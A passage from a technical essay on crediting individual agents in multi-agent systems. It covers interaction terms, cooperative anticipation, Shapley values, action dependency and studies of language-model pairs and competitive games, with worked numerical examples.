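The four line-ups make up what statisticians call a two-by-two factorial experiment. Each slot holds either the real agent or a stand-in, and the evaluator runs all four combinations. The interaction term is

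R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither),

where a stand-in takes the place of each absent agent. It is easier to interpret in this order:

[R(both) − R(second only)] − [R(first only) − R(neither)].

The left bracket is what the first agent adds beside its real partner, and the right bracket is what it adds beside a stand-in. In the mazes, the agent adds 1 in either case, so the interaction term is 0. In the convention game, an A-player adds 1 beside another A-player and nothing beside a random agent, so the term is 1. Starting from the second agent gives the same number, so the term describes the pair and doesn't show how to divide the credit between them. The term is negative when an agent adds less beside its real partner than beside a stand-in, which can happen when the partner can do the job alone.

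For two teammates with a shared reward, cooperative anticipation can be rewritten as

ACoop = [interaction term + R(both) − R(neither)] / 4.

The score is (0 + 2)/4 in the mazes and (1 + 1)/4 in the convention game. It adds the interaction to the pair's total gain over two random agents, so a large gain from individual skill can make up for a lack of interaction.

The extra line-ups add little to the computation needed to measure cooperative anticipation. For a four-slot team and a pool of five, they increase the number of distinct line-ups from 1,300 to 1,450. Noise is a bigger problem, because the interaction term combines four estimates. In the earlier example with 400 unpaired episodes per line-up, the standard error is 0.057 for a replacement difference and 0.08 for the interaction term. Reducing the latter to 0.057 would take 800 episodes for each of four line-ups, or four times as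 many in total as the replacement difference needs.

In larger teams, the interaction between two agents can depend on who else is present. For example, suppose two agents lift a crate together and a third opens the gate it has to pass through. The interaction between the lifters is 1 when the third agent opens the gate and 0 when a stand-in leaves it shut. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, deal with the same issue for the inputs of a neural network, such as the two eyes in a picture of a face. They average the interaction over all sets of other inputs of a given size, then over the sizes. For the lifters, this gives 0.5.

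The equations of Zhang and colleagues also imply that the sum of an agent's average interactions with each teammate equals its replacement difference in the full team minus its replacement difference when all its teammates are stand-ins. An evaluator can therefore get this sum from four line-ups, however large the team. Within the sum, a positive interaction with one teammate can offset a negative one with another.

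### What can change the interaction term

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the interaction term unchanged, and doubling every reward doubles it. Other changes of scale can change its sign. For example, suppose two packers always fill 40 boxes together, either one fills 20 with a stand-in, and two stand-ins fill 10.

| Reward | Neither | One | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
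| Number of boxes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Number of doublings from 10 boxes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 for filling at least 20 boxes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The packers do the same work in all three rows. Whether they count as interacting depends on whether the evaluator cares about boxes, growth rates or reaching a target.

The positive result in the convention game is more robust than the zero in the mazes. It stays positive under any rescaling of the four average rewards that keeps their order, because an A-player adds nothing beside a random agent and something beside another A-player. The zero in the mazes would become positive if the upper half of the reward scale were stretched, and negative if the lower half were.

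The interaction term also depends on the choice of stand-in. For two A-players, it is 1 with a random stand-in, 4 with one that always plays B, and 0 with one that always plays A. In the mazes with averaged rewards, it is 0 with any stand-in, so trying several stand-ins is a useful check on whether contributions add up.

When an evaluator compares two candidates for the same slot by their replacement differences, the stand-in cancels out. With interaction terms it does not. For candidates a and b, partner o and stand-in ρ, the gap is

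[R(a, o) − R(b, o)] − [R(a, ρ) − R(b, ρ)].

A candidate can therefore get a higher interaction term by doing badly with the stand-in. When the partner is an A-player and the stand-in is a B-player, the agent that always plays A has an interaction term of 4, while the adaptive agent, which copies its partner's previous choice, has only 2. The two agents score almost the same with the partner, at 1 and 0.9, so nearly all of the gap comes from their scores with the stand-in, which are −1 and 0.9. A high interaction term can be a sign that an agent works well with only a few partners.

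Finally, the rule for combining results can create an interaction between agents that never meet. If the pair in the separate mazes earns 1 when both get out and −1 otherwise, the four rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1. The interaction term is then 2 and cooperative anticipation reaches its maximum of 1, even though the agents behave exactly as they did when their results were averaged.

Swapping in a competent partner with different habits can help distinguish individual skill from coordination. In the mazes, replacing one solver with another leaves the reward at 1, because each agent only needs a partner that solves its own maze. Replacing one of two A-players with an equally capable B-player lowers the reward from 1 to −1, because the remaining A-player needs a partner with the same convention.

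### Separate credits can miss joint effects

The same problem arises when developers divide a team's reward among its members during training. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that estimates each agent's credit by fitting a simple model to a batch of team rewards. In its basic form, the model gives each action of each agent a number and predicts the reward by adding the numbers for the chosen actions, so it cannot represent interactions between agents.

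To test this limitation, the researchers used a game called XOR, in which two agents each choose one of four numbered actions, the second after seeing the first's choice. The pair earns 1 if the two numbers are both even or both odd, and −1 otherwise, plus random noise. This is essentially the convention game, with even and odd in place of A and B. The researchers drew 200 pairs of policies, fitted the model to 64 noisy episodes for each pair, and then refitted it with an extra number for each of the 16 combinations of actions.

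The basic model explained 18.4% of the variance in rewards from new episodes, and the model with pair terms explained 64.3%. Even a perfect model could explain only about 80%, because the rest is noise. Adding pair terms also reduced the mean squared error in the second agent's credit from 1.742 to 0.643, and in the first agent's from 0.240 to 0.106.

Separate scores explained something even in a game that depends entirely on matching, probably because the policies favoured some actions over others. If the first agent prefers even numbers, the second agent's even numbers earn more on average, so the basic model gives them credit. They would lose this value with a partner that preferred odd numbers, just as an A-player's mean contribution depends on how many A-players are in the pool.

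The researchers also trained agents with each kind of credit. The table shows how far rewards fell short of the best possible during training, on a normalised scale where lower is better. In the comparison game, each agent's action contributed separately to the reward.

| Credit used in training | Separate contributions | Matching only |
|---|---|---|
| The team's reward, shared by both agents | 0.215 | 0.104 |
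| Separate terms | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| Separate and pair terms | 0.183 | 0.084 |

In the matching game, separate credits were worse than giving both agents the same reward, and adding pair terms made them better. When contributions were separate, adding pair terms reduced the share of variance the model explained from 70.7% to 68.2%, because the model had to estimate 16 unnecessary numbers from the same 64 episodes.

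Separate credits can still be useful when there is some interaction. In another experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues, teams of four earned rewards in which separate actions and pairs of actions mattered equally. The basic model's credits had a mean squared error of 0.92, against 1.76 for C3, the method that reruns the rest of the team after alternative messages. A simple but wrong model can be more accurate than a correct method that has only a few noisy runs. Adding pair terms also makes the model much larger, since ten agents with four actions each need 40 separate terms but 720 pair terms. The larger model still leaves out effects that require three agents.

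The XOR experiment concerns single actions, not whole policies, and its designers made the game as unfavourable as possible to giving each agent separate credit. It doesn't show how common rewards like this game's are in practice.

### Does the agent respond to its partner?

Since the reward rule can create or hide an interaction, it also helps to look at what the agents do. The action dependency of Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo is a weighted average over every pair of different line-up patterns, u and v:

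action dependency = Σ w(u) w(v) Δ(u, v) / Σ w(u) w(v).

Here w is the weight of a pattern, and Δ(u, v) is the distance between the agent's action sequences in the two patterns. When policies or environments involve chance, Δ compares the probabilities of the sequences, so that random variation doesn't count as a response. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance, and one simple option is the difference in how often the agent takes each action.

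In a ten-step convention game, the adaptive agent guesses on the first step and then copies its partner, so it plays A 95% of the time with an A-player and 5% of the time with a B-player. With one partner of each kind in the pool, its action dependency is 0.9, compared with 0 for an agent that always plays A. The next table lists these values alongside the interaction terms, with a random agent as the stand-in.

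| Pair | Interaction term | Action dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mazes, results averaged | 0 | 0 for both |
| Separate mazes, both must get out | 2 | 0 for both |
| Two A-players | 1 | 0 for both |
| Adaptive agent and A-player | 0.9 | 0.9 for the adaptive agent, 0 for the A-player |
| Two adaptive agents | 0 | 0.9 for both |

Two agents that always play A coordinate perfectly without responding to each other, because their convention was fixed in advance. A zero action dependency therefore shows that the agent is not adjusting to its partner, but the two may still be coordinating.

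Two adaptive agents have the opposite problem. Each copies the other's previous choice, so they match at every step if their first guesses match and clash at every step if they don't. Their average reward is 0, no better than that of two random agents, although each responds fully to the other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore also measure "reward dependency", which compares an agent's expected rewards across line-ups in the same way. They point out that either dependency can occur without the other. The averaged mazes have reward dependency without action dependency, because a better partner raises an agent's reward but doesn't change what it does.

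Action dependency also has practical weaknesses. An early response can send an agent down a different path, after which its actions keep differing even though it never responds again. In robot soccer, an opponent can knock a player over and force it to stand up, which changes its actions without showing any social skill. The measure also depends on the composition of the pool. With nine A-players and one B-player, only nine of the 45 pairs of partners differ in convention, and the adaptive agent's action dependency falls from 0.9 to 0.18.

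Estimates from a limited number of episodes will also be too high, because two samples of behaviour with the same partner are rarely identical. An evaluator can measure this effect by comparing two batches of episodes with the same partner, and use the result as a baseline.

### Making a teammate more certain

Action dependency shows whether an agent responds to others, but not which of their actions it responds to. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl et al., 2025) proposes Intended Cooperation Values to measure this. The method needs the probabilities that each agent's policy gives to its actions, but no rewards.

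In their opening example, two agents have to reach a target, and one of them can step on a key that unlocks a shorter path for the other. If the second agent was wavering between two routes and now strongly prefers the shorter one, the first agent gets credit for making it more certain. The measure of certainty is

log(number of available actions) − entropy of the policy,

where entropy describes how evenly the policy spreads its probability. With four available moves and logarithms to base 2, an agent split evenly between two of them has a certainty of 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If it then prefers one of the two by 90% to 10%, its certainty rises to about 1.53 bits, and the agent that opened the path gets a credit of 0.53.

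Agents usually act at the same time, so the method processes their actions one by one in a random order. After each action, it measures how much the certainty of the agents that have yet to act changes, then averages over time steps and orders, much as in the Shapley value. A second version measures consensus, meaning how similarly two agents would act in each other's position.

The researchers compared these credits with changes in value, the future reward predicted by the critics from training. They used three kinds of game:

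- **Foraging.** Three agents had to surround the same apple and pick it up together. When one of them took its place below the apple, its teammates became more certain where to go and the predicted reward rose. Over 500 episodes, the agents generally increased both their teammates' certainty and the predicted reward.
- **Tag.** Approaching predators made the prey more certain what to do, presumably to run away, while its predicted reward fell. The predators seemed to benefit from keeping their own options open.
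- **Football.** Shortly before one goal, teammates made the player with the ball more decided and opponents made it less so. Over 50 matches, however, neither group had a noticeable average effect on that player's certainty or predicted reward.

The results in tag show that greater certainty can be good or bad for the agent. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interpreting the values using knowledge of the game. In foraging, for example, certainty about picking up the apple is a good sign. Two adaptive agents in the convention game would also become more certain after seeing each other's first choice, and half the time they would be certain to clash.

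The evidence that the credits track success is also fairly weak. The researchers judged the match mainly from plots and compared the credits with critics' predictions instead of with the effect of actually replacing an agent. Critics can predict a team's total reward well and still be badly wrong about individual actions, as Moghaddasi found in the wildfire benchmark.

Intended Cooperation Values would correctly be zero in the separate mazes, where neither agent's move can affect the other's policy. They would also be zero for two A-players, which are always certain, so the measure misses coordination by fixed convention, as action dependency does. It can also miss help that a teammate doesn't notice. If one agent clears an obstacle before its partner can see it, the partner's action probabilities don't change at that moment, and the helper gets no credit.

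## When teammates can cover for one another, or all are needed

In teams of three or more, replacing one agent at a time can make every agent's measured contribution zero, or count the same success several times.

Suppose three agents guard a warehouse. In the alarm task, the team succeeds if at least one agent raises the alarm. In the vault task, it succeeds only if each agent opens a different lock. The team earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. The alarm and the locks all need a long code that a random agent almost never guesses, so a random stand-in contributes almost nothing.

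| Competent agents in the team | Alarm task | Vault task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the alarm task, each agent's replacement difference is 1 − 1 = 0, because the other two still raise the alarm. In the vault task it is 1 − (−1) = 2, because the team fails if any one of them is replaced. Three competent agents earn 2 more than three random ones in both tasks, but the three replacement differences add up to 0 for the alarm and 6 for the vault.

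Each difference correctly predicts the effect of replacing that agent alone, but the differences can be misleading when combined. An operator who sees three zeros and switches off all three guards will lose the alarm. An operator who pays the vault team by its replacement differences will pay for three successes when the team achieved only one.

The pattern changes only slightly when the agents are less reliable. If each agent enters its code correctly nine times in ten, the replacement difference is 0.018 for the alarm and 1.458 for the vault. An evaluator would need more than 500 episodes with each line-up to tell 0.018 from zero with any confidence, and so could easily conclude that good guards do nothing.

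Many tasks fall between these extremes. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) uses games in which agents choose how much effort to put into each task, and the reward depends on the lowest, the mean or the highest effort. A reward based on the highest effort resembles the alarm, and one based on the lowest resembles the vault. Suppose three agents put efforts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 into a single task, and a stand-in puts in 0.

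| Reward | Team's reward | Replacement differences | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | 0.9 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| Mean effort | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lowest effort | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |

The hardest-working agent has a difference of 0.3 under all three rules, though the team's reward ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. The differences add up to the team's gain only under the mean.

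The vault also shows why the inventors of cooperative anticipation warned about random agents in teams of more than two. Two agents get (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, the highest possible score, if the third is competent, but only (−1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0 if it is random, even though their own behavior is the same in both cases.

The inventors suggested extending the formula to the whole team. For three agents, one natural version is

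[3R(all three) − R(first only) − R(second only) − R(third only)] / 6,

with random agents in the remaining slots. This gives 0 for the alarm and 1 for the vault. It would also give 1 for a task that any two of the agents could do, so it shows that one agent is not enough but not how many are.

### The penalty for carrying a partner

Even in a team of two, cooperative anticipation falls when an agent can succeed with a weak partner. Suppose two candidate agents, P and Q, both earn 1 with the same competent partner, which earns −1 with a random agent. P earns 0.8 with a random agent and Q earns −1, so P has lower cooperative anticipation than Q.

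| Candidate | Reward with the partner | Reward with a random agent | Replacement difference with the partner | Cooperative anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | (1 + 1 − 0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.55 |
| Q | 1 | −1 | 2 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 |

P is as good as Q with a competent partner and far better with an incompetent one, yet its score is little more than half of Q's. The formula subtracts what the agent earns when paired with a random agent, so each extra 0.1 earned in that pairing lowers its score by 0.025. The interaction term is also lower for P than for Q, at 0.2 compared with 2, if two random agents earn −1.

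This makes sense for describing a testbed, because a task that P can nearly do without help is a poor test of whether P cooperates. But if the score is used to grade agents, it rewards an agent for failing whenever its partner is weak. It would also penalize Strouse and colleagues' more adaptable Overcooked agent, which did well even with untrained partners.

### Averaging over every order

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, objects to measuring a person's impact as the value of the world with them minus its value without them. The essay is about projects with several contributors, where this subtraction can give odd results, as it does with the alarm and the vault. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

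The idea is to build up the team one agent at a time, note how much the reward changes as each agent joins, and average over all the possible orders. Let N be the full team of n agents, and v(S) the expected reward when the agents in group S fill their own slots and stand-ins fill the others. Agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of agents in the group. The second bracket is what i adds to that group. The first is the probability that exactly those agents come before i in a random order, as *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) explains. In a team of three, this weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either teammate alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

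An alarm guard adds 2 only if it comes first, and a vault agent adds 2 only if it comes last. Each has a 1/3 chance of coming in that position, so its Shapley value is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. In each task, the three agents' values add up to 2, the team's gain.

The total is always right, because it follows from one of four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the team's whole gain, v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty group.
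- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Linearity: if the reward is the sum of two other rewards, an agent's value is the sum of its values for those two, and doubling the reward doubles the value.

No other rule satisfies all four axioms, a result that Zhang and colleagues credit to Weber. But the axioms also make the Shapley values the same for the alarm and the vault. The three agents are interchangeable in both tasks, so symmetry gives them equal values, and efficiency makes each value a third of 2. Any other rule that divides the whole gain and treats interchangeable agents alike would also give each agent 2/3. Dividing the credit differently won't help, because reducing each agent's results to one share loses the information that distinguishes the tasks.

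The Shapley value does put the two candidates from the carrying example in a more sensible order. If two random agents earn −1, P adds 1.8 beside a random agent and 2 beside its partner, so its value is the average, 1.9. Q adds 0 and 2, so its value is 1. However, the partner's own value falls from 1 beside Q to 0.1 beside P, because P hardly needs it.

### Reporting the line-ups separately

The Shapley value is also the simple average of what an agent adds when it joins no teammates, one teammate, two teammates and so on. Listing these figures instead of averaging them distinguishes tasks where teammates can cover for one another from tasks where all are needed.

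| Task | Added to no teammates | Added to one | Added to two | Average (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, where any one agent suffices | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Any two agents suffice | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Vault, where the team needs all three | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

The figure for joining two teammates is the ordinary replacement difference. It separates the vault from the other two tasks, but it can't distinguish the alarm from the two-agent task because it is zero for both. The figure for joining no teammates separates the alarm from the other two tasks.

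A report should therefore give four sets of results separately: the full team, the team with each agent replaced in turn, each agent with stand-ins for all its teammates, and a team made up entirely of stand-ins. For n agents this takes 2n + 2 line-ups, which covers all eight possible line-ups for three agents but only 22 of 1,024 for ten.

In a larger team, these results can miss gains that appear only in groups of intermediate size. If any five agents out of ten suffice, each one adds nothing when alone among stand-ins and nothing to the other nine agents, although the full team earns 2 more than ten stand-ins. When the full team earns more but neither comparison shows a gain, the evaluator has to test the sizes in between.

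### What the full calculation costs

An exact Shapley calculation requires a result for every possible group of agents, including the empty one. A team of n agents has 2ⁿ groups, which is 32 for five agents, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty, and each group requires enough episodes for a reliable mean. Tešić and colleagues describe this growth as the main obstacle to using the Shapley value, and point to approximations designed to reduce the number of game simulations and computing time.

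The Shapley value requires proportionally less extra evaluation when the evaluator already planned to average over a partner pool. For one focal agent, a four-slot team and a pool of five, the replacement difference requires 1,000 distinct line-ups. The Shapley value averaged over the same teams requires only 1,535, because different teams share most of the line-ups that contain stand-ins.

For larger teams, the evaluator needs to sample, as Heuillet and colleagues did. The evaluator draws an order at random, adds the agents one by one, and records each agent's contribution. In the alarm task, a contribution is 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so 1,000 sampled orders would give a standard error of about 0.03, not counting randomness within the episodes. The evaluator can also sort the same samples by the number of teammates already present to get the figures for each group size without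 further runs.

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* applies Shapley values to a working system. Four versions of the language model Qwen3, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each propose a plan for a task. All four score every plan, and the system gives the task to the agent whose plan best balances expected value and cost. To compute an agent's Shapley value, the researchers removed it from every role, so the value includes what the agent contributes by judging the others' plans.

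The table gives the agents' shares of the total and the success rates for a version of the system that does not learn from earlier auctions.

| Coding tasks | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | Best agent alone | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 23.2% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 28.7% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Hardest | 0.0% | 9.6% | 24.6% | 65.8% | 22.8% | 24.1% |

On the simplest tasks, the agents get nearly equal shares because they can stand in for one another. The shares would also be nearly equal if the team needed all four agents, but the success rates rule that out, since one agent alone solves almost as many of these tasks as the four together. On the hardest tasks, the best agent alone also comes close to the full team, but the smallest models cannot replace the largest, whose share rises to almost two thirds.

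When agents could revise their plans after seeing past winners and losers, the largest model's share on the hardest coding tasks fell to 30.4% and the smallest's rose to 9.3%. The largest model's teammates had become better substitutes for it, so its lower share doesn't mean that it got worse.

### The Collaboration Tax

An agent can have a positive Shapley value even when it lowers the score of the team it is in. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much performance language models lose when they have to work in pairs, reports six such cases.

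They built 32 puzzles, such as mazes, family trees and meeting schedules, most of which a single capable model can solve when given the whole puzzle. They then split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which is enough to find the answer. In one condition, a single model received both views and could revise its answer once. In the other, two copies of the model received one view each and messaged each other for up to 50 exchanges. A program scored every answer from 0 to 1. They tested eleven models from seven providers, running each puzzle 50 times in each condition. The "collaboration tax" is the single model's score minus the pair's.

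On average, pairs scored 28% lower than the single model. The loss was 44% on spatial puzzles, 24% on puzzles about relations and 15% on puzzles with constraints to satisfy, and stronger models generally lost less. A single agent that received both partial views kept at least 93% of its score on each kind of puzzle, so most of the loss came from dividing the work between two agents. Pairs often made claims that neither view supported, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Instructing them to cite sources, ask questions, combine the views and recheck the answer recovered about 38% of the loss.

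Sun and colleagues also paired a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with each of three stronger ones. Two copies of nano scored 0.352.

| Stronger model | Two copies of it | With nano, stronger model starting | With nano, nano starting | Nano's Shapley value in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.107 and 0.108 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.063 and 0.088 |
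| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.139 and 0.134 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the one-model scores mean. Its appendix defines them as what each model earns alone with the whole puzzle, but the figures it uses are those of two copies working as a pair. Two Sonnets scored 0.869, while Sonnet alone scored 0.945. The difference 0.731 − 0.869 = −0.138 is therefore the effect of replacing the second of two Sonnets with nano, not of giving a lone Sonnet a helper. This is nano's replacement difference with Sonnet as the stand-in.

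With two players there are only two orders, so nano's Shapley value is easy to take apart. If nano comes first, it raises the score from 0, the value the formula assigns to having no agents, to 0.352. If it comes second, it changes Sonnet's 0.869 to 0.731. The average is

(0.352 − 0.138)/2 = 0.107.

Both figures are correct. An operator who has two Sonnets and is deciding whether to replace one with the cheaper nano can use −0.138. Someone who wants to divide the pair's score of 0.731 between its members can use the Shapley values, 0.624 for Sonnet and 0.107 for nano. Nano's share is positive because two nanos are much better than no answer, which outweighs the harm nano does beside Sonnet, but that is a weak reason to keep nano in the team.

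The sign of nano's Shapley value also depends on the zero point. It would be negative if the evaluator compared the teams with a pair of stand-ins that scored more than 0.214 by guessing, and the other scores stayed the same.

Yang and colleagues take a negative Shapley value to mean that an agent reduces the system's performance. A negative value does show that the agent lowers the result of at least one group, but that group may not be the team the operator runs. A positive value also does not mean the agent is harmless. Nano's value was positive in all six mixed pairs, but replacing it with a second copy of the stronger model would have raised the score in each.

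A strong agent can also partly make up for a weak one. Replacing one of two nanos with Sonnet raises the score by 0.379, and replacing the other adds only 0.138 more. Both agents are needed because each holds information that the other needs, but one strong agent seems able to do much of the thinking for both. Nano would therefore probably look valuable if it were compared with a silent replacement, since it at least passes on what it can see.

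Sun and colleagues emphasise that every member's Shapley value is lower than its one-model score. A member's value falls below its own score whenever the pair scores less than the sum of its members' one-model scores. This could hardly have turned out otherwise here, because no pair can score above 1 and the sums are 1.221 for Sonnet and nano, 1.284 for GPT-5 and nano, and 1.154 for DeepSeek and nano. Even two perfect agents, each scoring 1 alone and 1 together, would get Shapley values of only 0.5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the models collaborate.

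The drop in the joint scores is better evidence, though it comes from only three pairs, all with the same weak model. Sun and colleagues say it shows that the pattern exists, but not how large it is in general.

### Repeated agents and opponents

The Shapley formula assumes that all players are different and belong to one team. Line-ups often break both assumptions, since the same agent can fill several slots and there may be an opposing team. *Heterogeneity Breaks the Game* (Zhao and Hernández-Orallo, 2022) addresses this by evaluating cooperation and competition with multisets, which are collections that can contain the same item more than once. According to Tešić and colleagues, a group that includes both researchers, the extended Shapley value applies to competitive games with any degree of variety, from teams of identical copies to teams with no duplicates.

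When a team includes several copies of the same agent, credit depends on whether each slot or each policy counts as a player. Suppose two copies of agent A and one agent B guard the alarm. If each slot is a player, each gets 2/3, so A's copies get 4/3 between them. If each policy is a player, both copies of A are added or removed together, and A and B get 1 each. B's credit rises by half although no agent's behaviour has changed. Counting slots suits an operator who can remove one copy at a time, and counting policies suits one who has to decide whether to use A at all.

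Repeated agents also reduce the amount of computation. When the slots are interchangeable, only the number of copies of each agent matters, so evaluating a team of twenty identical agents takes 21 line-ups instead of more than a million. With two teams of three and five kinds of agent, there are 125 ways to fill each team's slots but only 35 different mixes, which cuts the possible matches from 15,625 to 1,225.

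Opponents can determine whether teammates are interchangeable or indispensable. Suppose any one of three defenders can stop a weak attack, but stopping a strong one takes all three. Each defender's replacement difference is 0 against weak attackers and 2 against strong ones. The average is 1 if both kinds are equally common, and 0.2 if 90% of the attackers are weak. The Shapley value is 2/3 against either kind and so, by linearity, 2/3 against any mixture. A defender's average replacement difference therefore depends on the mix of opponents, but its Shapley value is the same whether the defence has two agents to spare or none. A coach would need separate results for each kind of opponent to know when it is safe to rest a defender.

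## When each agent has its own reward

Replacing an agent changes a single number when teammates share one reward. If each agent has its own reward, the evaluator has to choose whose reward to measure as well as which agent to replace. For example, if a shop gets a better manager who draws customers away from the shop next door, the manager's contribution is positive in the first shop's accounts and negative in the second's.

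For a focal agent in slot i and a replacement policy ρ, the two results are

effect on its own slot = Rᵢ(focal agent, others) − Rᵢ(ρ, others)

effect on agent j = Rⱼ(focal agent, others) − Rⱼ(ρ, others),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the expected average rewards in slots i and j. Both come from the same two line-ups, so the second costs no extra episodes.

*CEO Arena* (2026) makes this comparison in a simulated market where AI agents run competing companies. Some agents increased their own company's return while the market as a whole lost. Each agent's effect on a given rival was fairly stable. Judging from their records, the agents seem to have captured each other's customers and provoked each other into spending more, but these explanations still need testing. The returns also leave out consumers, who may gain when companies compete harder.

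### Replacing the opponent

Competitive anticipation, or AComp, is the counterpart of cooperative anticipation in the 2014 paper by Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo. It keeps the focal agent in place, replaces its opponent with a random agent and reads the focal agent's reward:

AComp = [R₁(focal agent, opponent) − R₁(focal agent, random agent)] / 2.

The reasoning is that an agent able to predict its opponent should do better when the opponent follows a pattern than when it acts at random. For example, a predator that learns which way the prey tends to run will catch it more often.

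However, the score also rises when the opponent is easier to beat. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Every player averages 0 against a random opponent, so AComp is half the focal agent's score against the real one. If the focal agent wins on a match and both players always show heads, its AComp is 1/2, the highest possible value in this game, even though it hasn't predicted anything.

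### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect either cooperates by keeping silent or defects by blaming the other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rescale the prison sentences to rewards between 1 for the shortest and −1 for the longest. Each cell gives the agent's reward and then its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1/3, 1/3 | −1, 1 |
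| Agent defects | 1, −1 | −1/3, −1/3 |

An agent that cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own reward by 2/3 and raises its partner's by 4/3, whatever the partner does. A random agent cooperates half the time, so replacing a steady cooperator with one reverses half of each effect. If the partner always cooperates, the swap lowers the partner's reward from 1/3 to −1/3 and raises the reward in the replaced slot from 1/3 to 2/3. Compared with a random agent, the cooperator therefore raised its partner's reward by 2/3 and lowered its own by 1/3.

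Competitive anticipation ranges from −2/3 to 2/3 in this game. An agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both score 1/3 against a steady cooperator, because that partner cooperates more often than a random agent does. To get close to 2/3, an agent has to defect against the steady cooperator, earning 1, but cooperate with the random agent in the comparison run. Cooperating there earns it −1/3, and this low reward raises its score.

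Cooperative anticipation has no value here because neither suspect has a teammate. Its inventors admit this seems odd when one of the actions is called "cooperate", but explain that cooperating in this game improves the other agent's reward and not the agent's own. They suggest treating the suspects as one team whose reward is the mean of their individual rewards.

This removes the dilemma, because cooperating now always raises the agent's reward by 1/3. Agents that learn from the averaged reward may therefore behave differently. An evaluator who wants to study how agents behave in the original game should let them receive their own rewards and average those rewards afterwards.

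With averaged rewards, two cooperators earn 1/3, a cooperator and a random agent earn 1/6, and two random agents earn 0. The scores for the two cooperators are

ACoop = (1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6)/4 = 1/12

interaction term = 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 0 = 0.

In the convention game, two A-players had an ACoop of 0.5 and an interaction term of 1. An A-player helps only a partner that makes the same choice, whereas a cooperating suspect helps its partner by the same amount whatever the partner does. Giving up reward to help a partner is therefore different from coordinating with it, and an agent can do either without the other.

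The zero interaction term depends on these evenly spaced payoffs. In a common version of the game, a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. With those payoffs, the interaction term for two cooperators is −0.25.

Averaging also assumes that the agents' rewards are on comparable scales. If we multiplied the partner's rewards by 0.4, the partner would still rank the outcomes in the same order. But a cooperating agent would then give up a reward of 2/3 to provide its partner with about 0.53, which would lower the average. Reporting the two effects separately avoids this problem.

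Separate figures for each agent matter more when there are three or more agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo extend cooperative anticipation to agents on different teams when there are at least three teams, because two teams can side against a third. Suppose a poker player deliberately plays badly and loses 1, and as a result a friend gains 3 and a third player loses 2. The changes add up to zero, so the total would not reveal the collusion. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* looks for such advantages with a "collusion table", which records how colluding players benefit without assuming how they collude.

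### When helping pays

Whether cooperation is a sacrifice depends on the partner. Suppose the suspects play many times, and the partner is a copycat that begins by cooperating and then repeats the agent's previous choice. A random agent paired with a copycat averages a reward of 0, and so does the copycat. The next table compares two focal agents with a random stand-in, ignoring the first step.

| Focal agent | Partner | Effect on its own slot | Effect on the partner |
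|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Always cooperates | Copycat | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| Always defects | Copycat | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward when its partner always cooperates, but raises it when its partner is a copycat. An agent that cares only about its own reward would therefore cooperate with a copycat, at least until near the end of the game.

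*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found this effect in simulated players that gave an adjustable weight to their partner's outcome. When the players expected strong reciprocity, planning further ahead could greatly increase cooperation without any change in that weight. When they expected weak or negative reciprocity, planning further ahead could slightly reduce cooperation.

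### Comparing the agent with a self-interested one

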